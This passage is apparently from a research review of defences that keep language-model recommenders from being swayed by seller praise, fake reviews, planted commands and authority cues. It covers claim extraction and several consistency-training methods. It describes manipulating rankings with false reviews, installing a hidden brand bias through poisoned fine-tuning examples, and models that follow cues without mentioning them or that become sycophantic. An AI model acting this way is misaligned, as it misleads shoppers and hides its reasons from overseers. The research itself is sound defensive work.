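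Sieve uses a language model to extract claims from the reviews. Each claim needs a concrete attribute, an observation about it, and a positive or negative direction. General praise, emotion, recommendations, urgency and statements about popularity do not qualify. Sieve then merges claims that mean the same thing. If $E_i$ contains all the claims from the reviews of product $i$, and $\psi$ converts a claim into a standard attribute $a$, dimension $d$ and direction $s$, the recommender receives

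$$x_{i,a,d,s}=\max_{e\in E_i}\mathbb{1}[\psi(e)=(a,d,s)]$$

This equals 1 if at least one review contains the claim and 0 otherwise. Four invented reviews of a coat show the effect.

| Review | Extracted claim |
|---|---|
| "Dry after two hours of rain." | Waterproofing, positive |
| "Not a drop got through." | Waterproofing, positive |
| "The seams leaked in a storm." | Waterproofing, negative |
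| "Best coat ever, everyone loves it!" | None |

The recommender is told that the reviews contain both positive and negative evidence about waterproofing, but not that two reviewers stayed dry and one got wet.

To test Sieve, Hou and colleagues took the product that a model ranked last in each category and added a sentence of empty praise to each of its reviews. With Sieve, the product rose only two places for both GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. Some of that rise may be random, because a product in last place can only move up. When the attacker knew how Sieve worked and wrote the praise accordingly, the product rose five places for GPT-5.5 and seven for Qwen3.5.

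Merging was essential even against empty praise. When Hou and colleagues kept the extraction step but removed merging, the product rose by 13 places with GPT-5.5 and 17 with Qwen3.5. Praise that names no attribute should produce no claims to merge, so the extraction step probably turned some of the praise into claims, and merging kept those claims from accumulating.

Invented claims about real attributes are harder to stop because Sieve does not check facts. The table shows how many places the last-ranked product rose when 20%, 60% and 100% of its reviews contained such claims. The lists averaged about 52 products.

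| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13, 28, 40 | 18, 33, 44 |
| Warning in the prompt | 12, 25, 37 | 16, 24, 39 |
| Sieve | 10, 13, 14 | 12, 14, 16 |

The warning made little difference at any level. Sieve helped little when a fifth of the reviews contained false claims, but it almost stopped further false reviews from adding to the effect. With Sieve, a seller therefore gains little from buying hundreds of fake reviews, but can still benefit from a few that make specific false claims.

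Ignoring repetition is right when reviews copy each other, but it discards evidence when they are independent. Suppose a complaint about leaking is twice as likely if a coat has bad seams. One complaint then doubles the odds that the seams are bad, and ten independent complaints multiply them by $2^{10}=1{,}024$. Sieve passes on a 1 whether there is one complaint or ten. A coat with 300 reports of staying dry and one of leaking gets the same waterproofing entry as a coat with those counts reversed.

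Sieve also discards evidence that some shoppers want. Hou and colleagues evaluated their system with 100 invented shopper profiles, and one of the nine traits in each profile is how much the shopper relies on other customers' experience. The number of satisfied buyers is a legitimate criterion for shoppers who rely heavily on that experience, but the merged reviews no longer contain it. Brand names stay in the product data, so Sieve does not protect against a preference for known brands.

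On unmanipulated Taobao listings, Sieve slightly raised the share of GPT-5.5's top ten recommendations that suited the shopper, from 56.0% to 57.1%, as judged by another language model. The text processed per request grew from about 87,000 to 150,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the time from 20 to 23 seconds. A shop could reduce these increases by preparing the claims in advance. The complete ANTIDOTE system, which also searches for a wider range of products, raised the share of suitable recommendations to 58.2%.

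### Fine-tuning on 50 hiring examples

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to names and reviews without removing them from the input. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two open models on 50 items from their recruitment test and held out the other 150. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the reasoning for the models to imitate. Each example included reasons why the best candidate was better on the stated criteria, and examples with a cue in the pool also included an explicit argument against the cue.

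A rise in cued accuracy after such training can mean that the model has become better at comparing candidates in general, or that the cue now does less damage. These two parts add up to the whole:

$$\Delta\text{cued accuracy}=\Delta\text{clean accuracy}+\Delta(\text{cued accuracy}-\text{clean accuracy})$$

where $\Delta$ is the change from before to after training. The table calls the first part general improvement and the second resistance, both in percentage points. "Distraction" is an irrelevant remark added to a candidate's profile.

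| Model and cue | Clean accuracy | Cued accuracy | General improvement | Resistance | Robustness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, authority | 71.3% → 78.0% | 68.0% → 76.0% | +6.7 | +1.3 | 74.7% → 70.7% |
| Qwen-14B, brand | 78.7% → 83.3% | 82.0% → 82.0% | +4.7 | −4.7 | 76.0% → 78.0% |
| Qwen-14B, distraction | 56.0% → 66.7% | 46.7% → 61.3% | +10.7 | +4.0 | 66.7% → 72.0% |
| Qwen-14B, planted command | 62.0% → 63.3% | 59.3% → 74.0% | +1.3 | +13.3 | 59.3% → 63.3% |
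| DeepSeek-14B, authority | 81.3% → 82.0% | 68.7% → 76.7% | +0.7 | +7.3 | 73.3% → 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-14B, brand | 79.3% → 82.7% | 76.7% → 82.7% | +3.3 | +2.7 | 74.0% → 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-14B, distraction | 73.3% → 76.7% | 60.0% → 60.0% | +3.3 | −3.3 | 72.7% → 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-14B, planted command | 66.7% → 62.0% | 61.3% → 68.7% | −4.7 | +12.0 | 58.7% → 59.3% |

After training, both models were eight points more accurate under the authority cue. Most of Qwen's gain came from general improvement, and its robustness rate fell. Nearly all of DeepSeek's gain came from resisting the cue, perhaps because the cue had lowered its accuracy by almost 13 points before training, compared with only three for Qwen.

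Resistance to the brand and distraction cues showed no consistent gain, rising in two of the four rows and falling in the other two. Qwen's resistance to the brand cue fell because the cue had raised its accuracy by three points before training and lowered it by only one afterwards. Averaged over all eight rows, cued accuracy rose by 7.3 points, with 3.3 from general improvement and 4.1 from resistance (figures are rounded). Excluding the planted-command rows, the average gain in resistance was only 1.2 points.

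After training, both models chose the best candidate more often when a worse candidate's profile contained a planted command than when no profile did, by 10.7 points for Qwen and 6.7 for DeepSeek. A model that ignored the command would do equally well in both cases. The models may have learned that a candidate whose profile contains a command is always a wrong answer, which leaves one fewer rival to compare. Ruling out such candidates is sensible when the command is something like "Rank #1", but treating endorsements the same way would exclude a best candidate who has a good reference, a case that the benchmark does not contain.

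### How much 150 test items can show

With the authority cue, Qwen chose the best candidate in 102 of the 150 test items before training and 114 afterwards. If these results came from two separate samples of 150 items, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times0.32}{150}+\frac{0.76\times0.24}{150}}\approx0.052$$

or 5.2 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about 10 points. The gain of 8 points could then plausibly be anything from a loss of 2 to a gain of 18. Each resistance figure combines four accuracies, so its margin is wider still, at 13 to 16 points. On this calculation, none of the eight changes in resistance is distinguishable from zero.

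The two results actually come from the same 150 items, which allows a more precise comparison. Let $b$ be the number of items that went from wrong to right after training and $c$ the number that went from right to wrong. Here $b-c=12$, and with $n=150$ items the standard error becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Whether a net gain of 12 items could be due to chance depends on how many items changed between right and wrong. If training corrected 12 items and spoiled none, the margin of error would be about 4 points and the gain would be clear. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 18, the margin would be 9 points and the gain could still be due to chance. The 95% range excludes zero if no more than 38 items changed. Tang and colleagues do not report how many did, and the robustness rate cannot replace that number because it compares picks with and without the cue, not before and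 after training.

Pairing removes the uncertainty from some items being harder than others, but not the randomness in the model's answers. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so a second run of the same model might give different picks. Running each item several times would show how much of the gain persists across runs.

Some of the gain may come from practice at comparing candidates, which even a precise measurement would not reveal. Fine-tuning a second model on 50 clean pools, with reasoning that never mentions a cue, would show how much of the gain this practice explains. The held-out items come from the same domain as the training items and use the same kinds of cue, so the results do not show whether the training would help with recommending papers or coats. Later experiments use this kind of imitation as a baseline for other training methods.

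Tang and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to install a bias. A seller with access to the training data could add 50 examples that recommend its own coats, each with a plausible argument about warmth and stitching. They did not test this, but supervised fine-tuning includes no check on whether the reasons in an example are good. The trained bias would be harder to spot than a biased instruction in a prompt, which anyone with access to the prompt can read, and the model would have learned to write arguments that make its picks look justified. Swapping the makers' names on otherwise identical coats could still expose the bias.

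## Training for the same choice with and without the cue

Tang and colleagues needed a second model to explain why the best candidate was better and why the cue was irrelevant. A recommender can also supply its own training examples. If praise should not change the recommender's pick, the pick it makes without the praise can be its training target when the praise is present.

The goal of this training is *invariance*, which means that the recommender is as likely to pick each option with the cue as without it:

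$$\Pr[f(q,\tilde{O})=o]=\Pr[f(q,O)=o]\quad\text{for every option }o$$

Like the robustness rate, the requirement that a model make the same choice with and without the cue is defined without reference to which option is best. A model that fully meets it is equally accurate in both cases, whether that accuracy is high or low.

### From a recorded pick to a training example

*Consistency training* trains a model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it does to the same prompt without it. For the coat request, it works as follows:

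1. Give the recommender the three coats without any praise and record its answer, such as "Coat A, because it is the only one that is waterproof, warm enough and within budget."
2. Add the mountaineer's praise to one of the coats.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the request with the praise.

If $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the prompt with the cue and $y$ the recorded answer, training lowers $-\log\pi(y\mid\tilde{x})$. This is supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answer. It doesn't require anyone to know that coat A is the best one. If the recorded answer had been coat C, step 3 would teach the model to say C.

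Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this form of the method, BCT, in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a randomly chosen answer. Because the suggestion was sometimes correct, the model was less likely to learn to avoid it. A developer training a recommender should likewise sometimes attach the praise to coat A.

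Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model choose it 23 percentage points more often. After training, the increase was 3 points on held-out sets of questions. Across eight held-out types of bias, the average effect fell from 43 points to 27. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers to prompts without cues reduced that effect to 38 points, so about a third of the improvement may not come from training for consistency.

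BCT hardly affected position bias. Swapping the order of two answers changed 51% of the model's judgements before training and 49% after. Chua and colleagues point out that the method needs a prompt without the bias, but every list of options has an order. A listing that names the coat's maker poses the same problem.

### Matching text, activations, attention or rates

BCT trains the model to reproduce the whole recorded answer. That answer never mentions the mountaineer, who was not in the clean prompt, so the model also learns not to mention the praise. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found that when a cue still changed the answer after BCT, the two models they tested mentioned it much less often than they had before training. A developer who checked only the written reasons would overestimate the improvement,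 as they would with the instructions in Jinadu and colleagues' audit.

Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each piece of text in the prompt. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced it. Training lowers the average squared distance

$$\left\lVert h(\tilde{x})-h_0(x)\right\rVert^2$$

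where $h(\tilde{x})$ stands for the activations on the cued prompt and $h_0(x)$ for the untrained model's activations on the clean one. The comparison covers only the text after the cue, where the two prompts match word for word. If the praise sat at the end of the last coat's description, little more than the closing instructions would remain to compare.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes attention consistency training (AttCT). A language model's *attention heads* carry information from earlier words to later ones, and each head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to those earlier words. AttCT trains the model to distribute these weights over the shared text as it would if the cue were absent.

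Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which Imran and colleagues propose, matches only how often the model picks the cued option. It is a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each version of the prompt many times. Let $\tilde{p}$ be the share of answers that pick the cued option when the cue is present and $p$ the share when it is absent. An answer to the cued prompt earns

$$r=-(\tilde{p}-p)(t-\tilde{p})$$

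where $t$ is 1 if the answer picks the cued option and 0 if not. Suppose the recommender picks coat B 40% of the time with the praise and 5% without it. An answer naming B then earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer earns +0.14. If the praise had instead pushed B below its clean rate, the signs would be reversed and training would make B more likely.

The reward does not depend on the model's reasons, so it does not penalize the model for mentioning the praise. After RMCT, the models did not mention any held-out type of cue significantly less often, though one of the two mentioned the trained cue less. RMCT worked with as few as 64 training questions, whereas BCT needed at least 2,000. However, RMCT required 128 sampled answers to each version of each question.

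RMCT can also work without a clean prompt, because the target rate can be the average over all versions of a prompt. A developer could list the same coats in several orders, or with the makers' names swapped, and reward answers that move each version's rate toward that average. Imran and colleagues describe this option but used a clean prompt in all their experiments.

### Results on Gemini 2.5 Flash

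Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions in which the user prefers a wrong answer, then tested it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| Training | Avoided the suggested wrong answer | Accuracy without a suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| Preference optimisation | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 81.4% | 66.4% |

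BCT helped a little, and ACT's gain was within the margin of error. The model already resisted most suggestions, so there was little room to improve. On the open model Gemma 3 27B, BCT raised the score from 67.8% to 79.5%, and ACT raised it to 80.1%.

For preference optimisation, Irpan and colleagues used the model's answer to the prompt without the cue as the preferred answer and its answer to the cued prompt as the rejected one. This made Gemini more sycophantic, though it worked better than any other method on the smallest model. Training a model to copy an older model's answers lowered accuracy by 24 points, which is a good reason to train a model on examples it generates itself.

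These are exam questions with a suggestion from the user. Picking a lettered answer resembles picking from a candidate pool, but no model in this experiment or the ones below chose between products, papers or job candidates.

### Four methods on the same data

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (October 2026) compared all four methods on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They used 1,213 training questions, each preceded by a suggested answer, which was correct for 239 of them. The 1,703 test items paired 465 held-out questions with the trained type of cue and five held-out types.

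They also wrote down their predictions before running each experiment. Their predictions matched 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored. For example, they wrongly predicted that BCT would transfer best to held-out cues on Gemma.

The table shows how often a cue favoring a wrong answer caused a switch from the correct answer to the cued one. Each cell gives the rate for the cue used in training, then the average for the five held-out cue types.

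| Training | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0%, 54.6% | 55.5%, 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6%, 42.1% | 35.0%, 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1%, 47.9% | 23.6%, 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7%, 48.6% | 27.4%, 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1%, 28.2% | 4.2%, 18.8% |

All four methods reduced the trained cue's influence, and accuracy without a cue fell by at most five points. RMCT had the largest effect, but on Gemma part of the apparent resistance came from a tendency to answer D. The trained model chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, and a model that usually answers D will seem to resist any cue for another letter. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain because each kept its original settings, including different numbers of training updates.

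BCT left Llama's average on held-out cues unchanged because large effects on individual cues offset each other. After training, a planted earlier answer misled the model less often, but an argument for a wrong option misled it in 74.3% of cases, up from 50.9%. On Gemma, the rate for such arguments rose from 73.7% to 82.3%. Of all the cues, these arguments are the most like a seller's pitch, so training a recommender to ignore one-line endorsements could make it more susceptible to persuasive product descriptions.

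Fine-tuning Gemma on its own answers without any cue reduced its tendency to follow the trained cue two thirds as much as BCT did. The same control made Llama follow the cue slightly more.

Gautam and colleagues reported that AttCT almost eliminated sycophancy on held-out data. According to Gupta and colleagues, that test used new questions but reused the cue wordings from training. On the same test, Llama's remaining bias was 0.5 points after AttCT training that included those wordings and 6.2 points after AttCT training on other data.

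### Correct cues lose their influence too

To test for selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong both before and after training when given no cue. Before listing the answer options, they suggested either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
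|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

The two kinds of cue lost about the same amount of influence. The starting rates vary within each column because each trained model gets a different set of questions wrong.

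This follows from the training, since all four objectives are easiest to satisfy by ignoring the cue, and the cue was wrong in 80% of the training questions. Even on the 239 questions where the cue was correct, the recorded answer was often wrong, so BCT trained Gemma to give a different answer from the cue on 144 of them and Llama on 114.

Ignoring these particular cues was reasonable. With four options, a random suggestion is right 25% of the time, so one that is right 20% of the time gives no reason to switch answers. A bare "I believe the answer is B" also gives no sign of whether the suggestion is good, so the models could judge it only if they already had some idea of the right answer. The experiment shows that consistency training doesn't teach models to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and that a model trained this way loses accuracy if it later receives suggestions that are usually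 right. It doesn't show that the models lost this ability, because even before training they followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than incorrect ones.

### A cue in a different place

In training, the suggestions always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues moved them to other positions and measured how much of the harmful influence each method removed.

| Training | Gemma, before the question | Gemma, end of prompt | Llama, before the question | Llama, end of prompt |
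|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1% | 18.0% | 72.0% | −20.7% |
| ACT | 92.0% | 9.3% | 92.5% | 7.1% |
| AttCT | 91.2% | 2.5% | 92.0% | 5.4% |
| RMCT | 92.4% | 38.2% | 97.3% | 61.5% |

The negative figure means BCT made Llama follow cues at the end of the prompt more than before. Only RMCT on Llama kept most of its effect for cues in that position. RMCT's 38.2% falls to 10% under a stricter count that corrects for Gemma's tendency to answer D.

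Among cues that the untrained Llama followed at similar rates, ACT removed 82% of the influence of cues placed before the options and 17% of the influence of cues placed after them. The difference is therefore not explained by late cues being stronger before training.

In a shop, the praise usually sits inside one product's description, with other products listed before and after it. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so it gives little idea of how well the training would work on ordinary listings. Sellers also choose where to put the praise in a description, and could move it to wherever it works best.

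### The route from cue to answer remains

Earlier work by the same group had identified a few attention heads that carry a cue's influence to the answer. To test whether training had removed this route, Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to their no-cue values on the errors that cues still caused. This corrected 60% to 91% of those errors. In the untrained models, the same reset had corrected 82% on Gemma and 65% on Llama, while resetting random heads in the same layers never corrected more than 12%.

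The heads therefore still serve the same function, but the cue usually has less effect through them. For ACT and AttCT, most of the change is in earlier layers. Copying the attention weights from either of two blocks of those layers into the untrained model reproduced 49% to 73% of the corrections, while copying from the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. Irpan's and Gautam's groups both concluded that BCT works differently inside the model from methods that match internal states. Their conclusion may still hold, since they did not examine these heads.

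If the route from cue to choice is still there, later training might strengthen it again. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned every model for 125 steps on harmless instructions unrelated to cues. The rate at which Llama followed the trained cue rose from 23.6% to 43.4% in the model trained with ACT, from 4.2% to 19.2% in the one trained with RMCT, and from 55.5% to 69.9% in the one without consistency training. Most of the increase therefore seems to be a general effect of fine-tuning. Either way, a recommender that passed a test before an update may fail it afterwards.

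### Attempts to make BCT selective

Gupta and colleagues tried two ways of making the recorded answers depend on the value of the cue. Bayes-BCT uses Bayes' rule to raise the model's own probability for the suggested answer, assuming the suggestion is right 80% of the time, then samples the training answer from the resulting distribution. Gold-gated BCT uses the answer key to keep correct recorded answers, replace wrong ones with the suggestion when the suggestion is correct, and drop the other questions.

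Two other changes to the training data do not depend on whether the cue is right. Position-diverse BCT puts the suggestion at different places in the prompt, and response-only BCT trains the model only on the answer text, leaving out the prompt text and general instructions that ordinary BCT includes. The table shows by how many percentage points cue following fell on Gemma, averaged over all cue positions. A method counted as selective only if cue following fell at most half as much for correct cues as for wrong ones.

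| Training | Fall for correct cues | Fall for wrong cues | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 38.4 | 30.4 | 1.26 |
| Bayes-BCT | 27.6 | 19.1 | 1.45 |
| Gold-gated BCT | 24.3 | 22.9 | 1.06 |
| Position-diverse BCT | 66.8 | 53.4 | 1.25 |
| Response-only BCT | 65.2 | 56.5 | 1.15 |

No version came close. Bayes-BCT and gold-gated BCT mostly weakened the whole effect, and on Llama neither clearly reduced the following of wrong cues.

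Bayes-BCT treats every suggestion as 80% reliable although only 20% were correct, so its training answers often follow bad advice. Gold-gated BCT's failure is more surprising because all its training answers are correct. It may fail because the suggestion is still wrong in about two thirds of the questions it keeps, so distrusting suggestions still helps. Reinforcement learning on cues that are right half the time would remove that advantage.

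Varying the cue's position solved the position problem on Gemma, where the share of harmful influence removed rose from 18% to 93% for cues at the end of the prompt. On Llama, that share rose from −21% to 55%, but the share removed for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%.

### Mistakes in the clean choice

The main attraction of consistency training for recommenders is that it needs no correct answers, so it could use ordinary requests, even for hotels or gifts, where there may be no agreed best choice. A developer still has to decide which cues are irrelevant. If they added "90% off" to a listing and trained the model to make the same pick, they would teach it to ignore prices.

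Training a model to make the same choice with and without the cue preserves any mistakes it makes without the cue. In Tang and colleagues' tests, perfect consistency would recover the 38 points that Gemini 3 Pro lost with authority cues on papers, but it would also remove the 23 points that Qwen-14B gained with the FOMO cue in recruitment.

Consistency training can preserve a model's bias towards a known brand. In Chu and Hou's skincare pools without authority claims, every recorded pick would be the known brand. Training the model to make the same picks when an unknown rival adds such claims would stop it from recommending the rival. The model would then pass a test of resistance to authority claims while recommending only the known brand. To avoid this, a developer could mask the brand names before recording the pick, then train the model to make the same pick with the names visible.

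Another precaution is to discard bad picks that the model made without the cue. Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training can make a model consistently unsafe. In their experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, they kept only examples in which the model had refused the plain request. A recommender's developer would need correct answers to identify the bad picks, and the method was supposed to make those answers unnecessary.

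Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, trained models to have particular faults and then applied consistency training. Models that already confirmed users' wrong answers to maths problems did so more often afterwards, by an average of 10.0 points with BCT and 18.8 with ACT. The rise is clear for ACT, where the fault became less common in only two of 20 runs. With BCT, it became less common in seven, too many to be sure of the direction.

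Consistency training reduced other faults. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 48.5 points with BCT and 55.2 with ACT. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that appear in the same form across prompts and weakens those that vary. If so, it could strengthen a habit of always picking the known brand, which is a very stable fault. Their experiments did not clearly show this in the closest case, models that had learned to judge restaurant reviews by irrelevant features. These models improved in 14 of 20 runs with BCT and six of 20 with ACT, and either result could be due to chance.

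They induced all these faults artificially. In Llama models that had already been through instruction training, the average effect on sycophancy across their methods was close to zero. Commercial recommenders have also had instruction training, which may be why their clean answers are rarely sycophantic. That training has not removed their brand preferences, so it offers less reassurance about those.

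### When losing correct cues costs little

A shop could accept all this and still use consistency training, because most cues in its listings are sellers' claims, which provide almost no evidence. If a seller's praise for coat B has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, ignoring it leads to a worse pick only when the recommender is less than about 51.4% sure of coat A, and even then accuracy falls by less than three percentage points.

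Whether this training helps overall depends on how often the cue is good evidence and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose that misleading praise lowers an untrained recommender's accuracy by 10 points, that a reliable source raises it by 10, and that training removes both effects. If 90% of requests contain misleading praise and 10% contain a reliable source, training raises overall accuracy by 8 points. But suppose the requests are for electric heaters and the reliable source is a safety certificate. If a mistake from ignoring the certificate does nine times as much harm as a mistake from following praise, the harm that training prevents equals the harm it causes.

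This reply is strongest if the model learns to ignore only sellers' claims. When suggestions came before the answer options, training reduced their influence about as much in new wordings as in familiar ones, so the effect is not tied to particular phrases. Gupta and colleagues studied only cues that give no valid evidence, so their results don't show whether a trained model would also discount valid evidence, such as a laboratory's rain test.

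A model trained to resist jailbreaks can also learn to refuse harmless requests. BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test. On another test, made up of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, the share the model answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce this loss. For a shopping recommender, the equivalent examples would be listings in which a test report or certificate should change the pick. For those listings, the pick recorded without the report or certificate is the wrong training target.

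## Making the cue useless for earning reward

A recommender can earn reward by following cues that are usually right or opposing cues that are usually wrong. If the cue is right exactly half the time in a choice between two options, always following it and always opposing it are both no better than guessing. To do better, the model has to compare the options themselves.

*Treat Bias as Noise* (2026) proposed Epistemic Independence Training (EIT), a form of reinforcement learning based on this principle. Half of the training questions carry a misleading cue, which points to the wrong answer, and half carry a supportive cue, which points to the right one. For the coat request, the mountaineer would praise coat A as often as coat B. Unlike consistency training, EIT requires questions with known correct answers.

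### The reward

The reward has three parts. The accuracy part is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The structure part, worth 0.1, encourages the model to separate its fact-checking from its remarks about the cue. The independence part depends on how the answer relates to the cue. The table leaves out the structure part.

| Cue | Answer | Accuracy | Independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
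| Misleading | Rejects the cue, correct | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Misleading | Follows the cue, wrong | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Supportive | Agrees with the cue, correct | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Supportive | Rejects the cue, wrong | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Agreeing with a supportive cue earns no bonus, so the model gets credit only for being right. EIT penalizes following a misleading cue more than rejecting a supportive one, on the grounds that the first mistake is more serious.

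### Is ignoring the cue really the best policy?

According to the EIT paper, the best policy under this reward is to ignore the cue. This holds for a model that knows the answer, since the correct answer earns more in both cases, but not for a model that is unsure.

Let $q$ be the probability that the cued option is right, $\gamma_1$ the size of the independence reward for misleading cues (0.5) and $\gamma_2$ the penalty for supportive ones (0.3). The expected rewards are

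$$\text{accept the cue: } q-(1-q)\gamma_1$$

$$\text{reject the cue: } (1-q)(1+\gamma_1)-q\gamma_2$$

and they are equal when

$$q=\frac{1+2\gamma_1}{2+2\gamma_1+\gamma_2}$$

With EIT's own coefficients, this is 2/3.3, or about 61%. When the cue is right half the time, the reward favours rejecting it. A model with no idea of the answer earns 0.60 on average by rejecting the cue, about 0.43 by ignoring it and guessing, and 0.25 by accepting it.

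The same formula applies to a model that has some idea of the answer, if $q is its confidence in the cued option. Suppose a recommender is 55% sure that the praised coat is the better one. Picking it has an expected reward of about 0.33, and picking the other coat has an expected reward of 0.51. Training therefore favors the coat that the recommender thinks is slightly worse. This stops above 61% confidence, so the distortion affects only choices where the recommender sees the options as close.

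The break-even point is one half only if $\gamma_2=2\gamma_1$. The difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer is then the same for misleading and supportive cues. With EIT's coefficients, this difference is 2.0 for misleading cues and 1.3 for supportive ones.

These amounts matter only because EIT's published formula for advantages does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that standard GRPO does this division and the variant Dr. GRPO does not. With two options and the structure part set aside, a group contains only two reward values. If a share $s$ of the answers is right, division would give each right answer an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, whether the two rewards differ by 2.0 or 1.3. The tilt towards distrust would then disappear, and so would nearly all of the independence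 reward's effect.

### Results after training on popularity claims

EIT's developers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject exam. The only training cues were popularity claims, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The tests used subjects left out of training and added new types of cue, including expert endorsements and irrelevant remarks about someone's hobbies.

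| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0% | 84.4% |
| Popularity claim, misleading | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Popularity claim, supportive | 83.8% | 91.9% |
| Authority, misleading | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Authority, supportive | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Irrelevant remark, misleading | 45.9% | 85.0% |
| Correct answer listed first | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| Correct answer listed second | 47.7% | 40.9% |

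Training raised accuracy by 13.2 points when popularity claims were misleading. It also raised accuracy by 7.4 points when there was no cue, so resistance to the claims accounts for the remaining 5.8 points. Supportive claims still helped, so the model had not simply learned to oppose popularity claims.

The result for authority is much weaker than the rise from 73.1% to 75.6% suggests. Accuracy without a cue rose more, so a misleading endorsement lowered accuracy by 3.9 points before training and 8.8 points after it. The robustness rate rose from 68.5% to 72.9%, meaning the model changed its answers less often. But with two options, every changed answer is either a new error or a correction, and the published figures imply that new errors stayed at about 18% of all questions while corrections fell from about 14% to 9%. Expert endorsements therefore misled the model about as often as before.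 For popularity claims, by contrast, new errors fell from about 22% to 11%.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gives better evidence of transfer. Its accuracy under misleading authority cues rose from 70.4% to 80.5%, while its accuracy without a cue hardly changed (84.3% to 85.1%). Oddly, before training it beat Qwen3-4B by seven points on questions without cues, so something other than a lack of knowledge must have lowered the larger model's score. The reason may be answer length. Training capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and if the tests did too, a model that reasons at length may have run out of tokens before answering. Learning to reason more briefly would then raise accuracy on every kind of question.

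The location of the cues could also explain some of the weak transfer. Popularity claims came after the options, whereas endorsements appeared within the text of one option. Qwen3-4B improved most on irrelevant remarks, which came after the options, as the training cues did. EIT's developers acknowledge this confound.

Position bias did not improve, and both models still did far better when the correct answer came first. The fall in accuracy from 47.7% to 40.9% when the correct answer came second is probably a difference of only three questions, because the published second-position figures for both models, before and after EIT, all match whole numbers of correct answers out of 44. The abstract of *Treat Bias as Noise* claims transfer to authority, distraction and verbosity cues but does not mention position.

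### Other exams and models

The developers also tested the trained Qwen3-4B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They trained two more models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way. The table shows how many points lower each model's accuracy was with a misleading cue than without a cue.

| Model and test | Lost to popularity claims | Lost to authority |
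|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 16.0 → 6.7 | 13.9 → 4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 6.9 → 1.1 | 3.9 → 8.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 7.1 → 5.2 | 5.8 → 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2 → 25.3 | 40.7 → 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedQA | 4.5 → 1.0 | 33.0 → 26.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, HellaSwag | 11.0 → 12.5 | 53.5 → 42.0 |

The accuracy loss from authority endorsements shrank in four of the six rows, so some resistance seems to carry over from popularity claims to endorsements. But the remaining loss is large. On HellaSwag, a misleading endorsement still cut the trained model's accuracy from 85.0% to 43.0%. Llama was right only 38.3% of the time when an endorsement pointed to the wrong answer, although that was nearly twice its rate before training.

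Larger pools may be harder too. When the questions had their original ten options, the trained Qwen3-4B kept its pick under 87.2% of misleading popularity claims but only 50.8% of misleading endorsements, up from 37.5% before training.

At least for popularity claims, the training helped more than using a larger model. When the claims were misleading, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 83.3%, compared with 72.5% for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 75.2% for the untrained Qwen3-14B.

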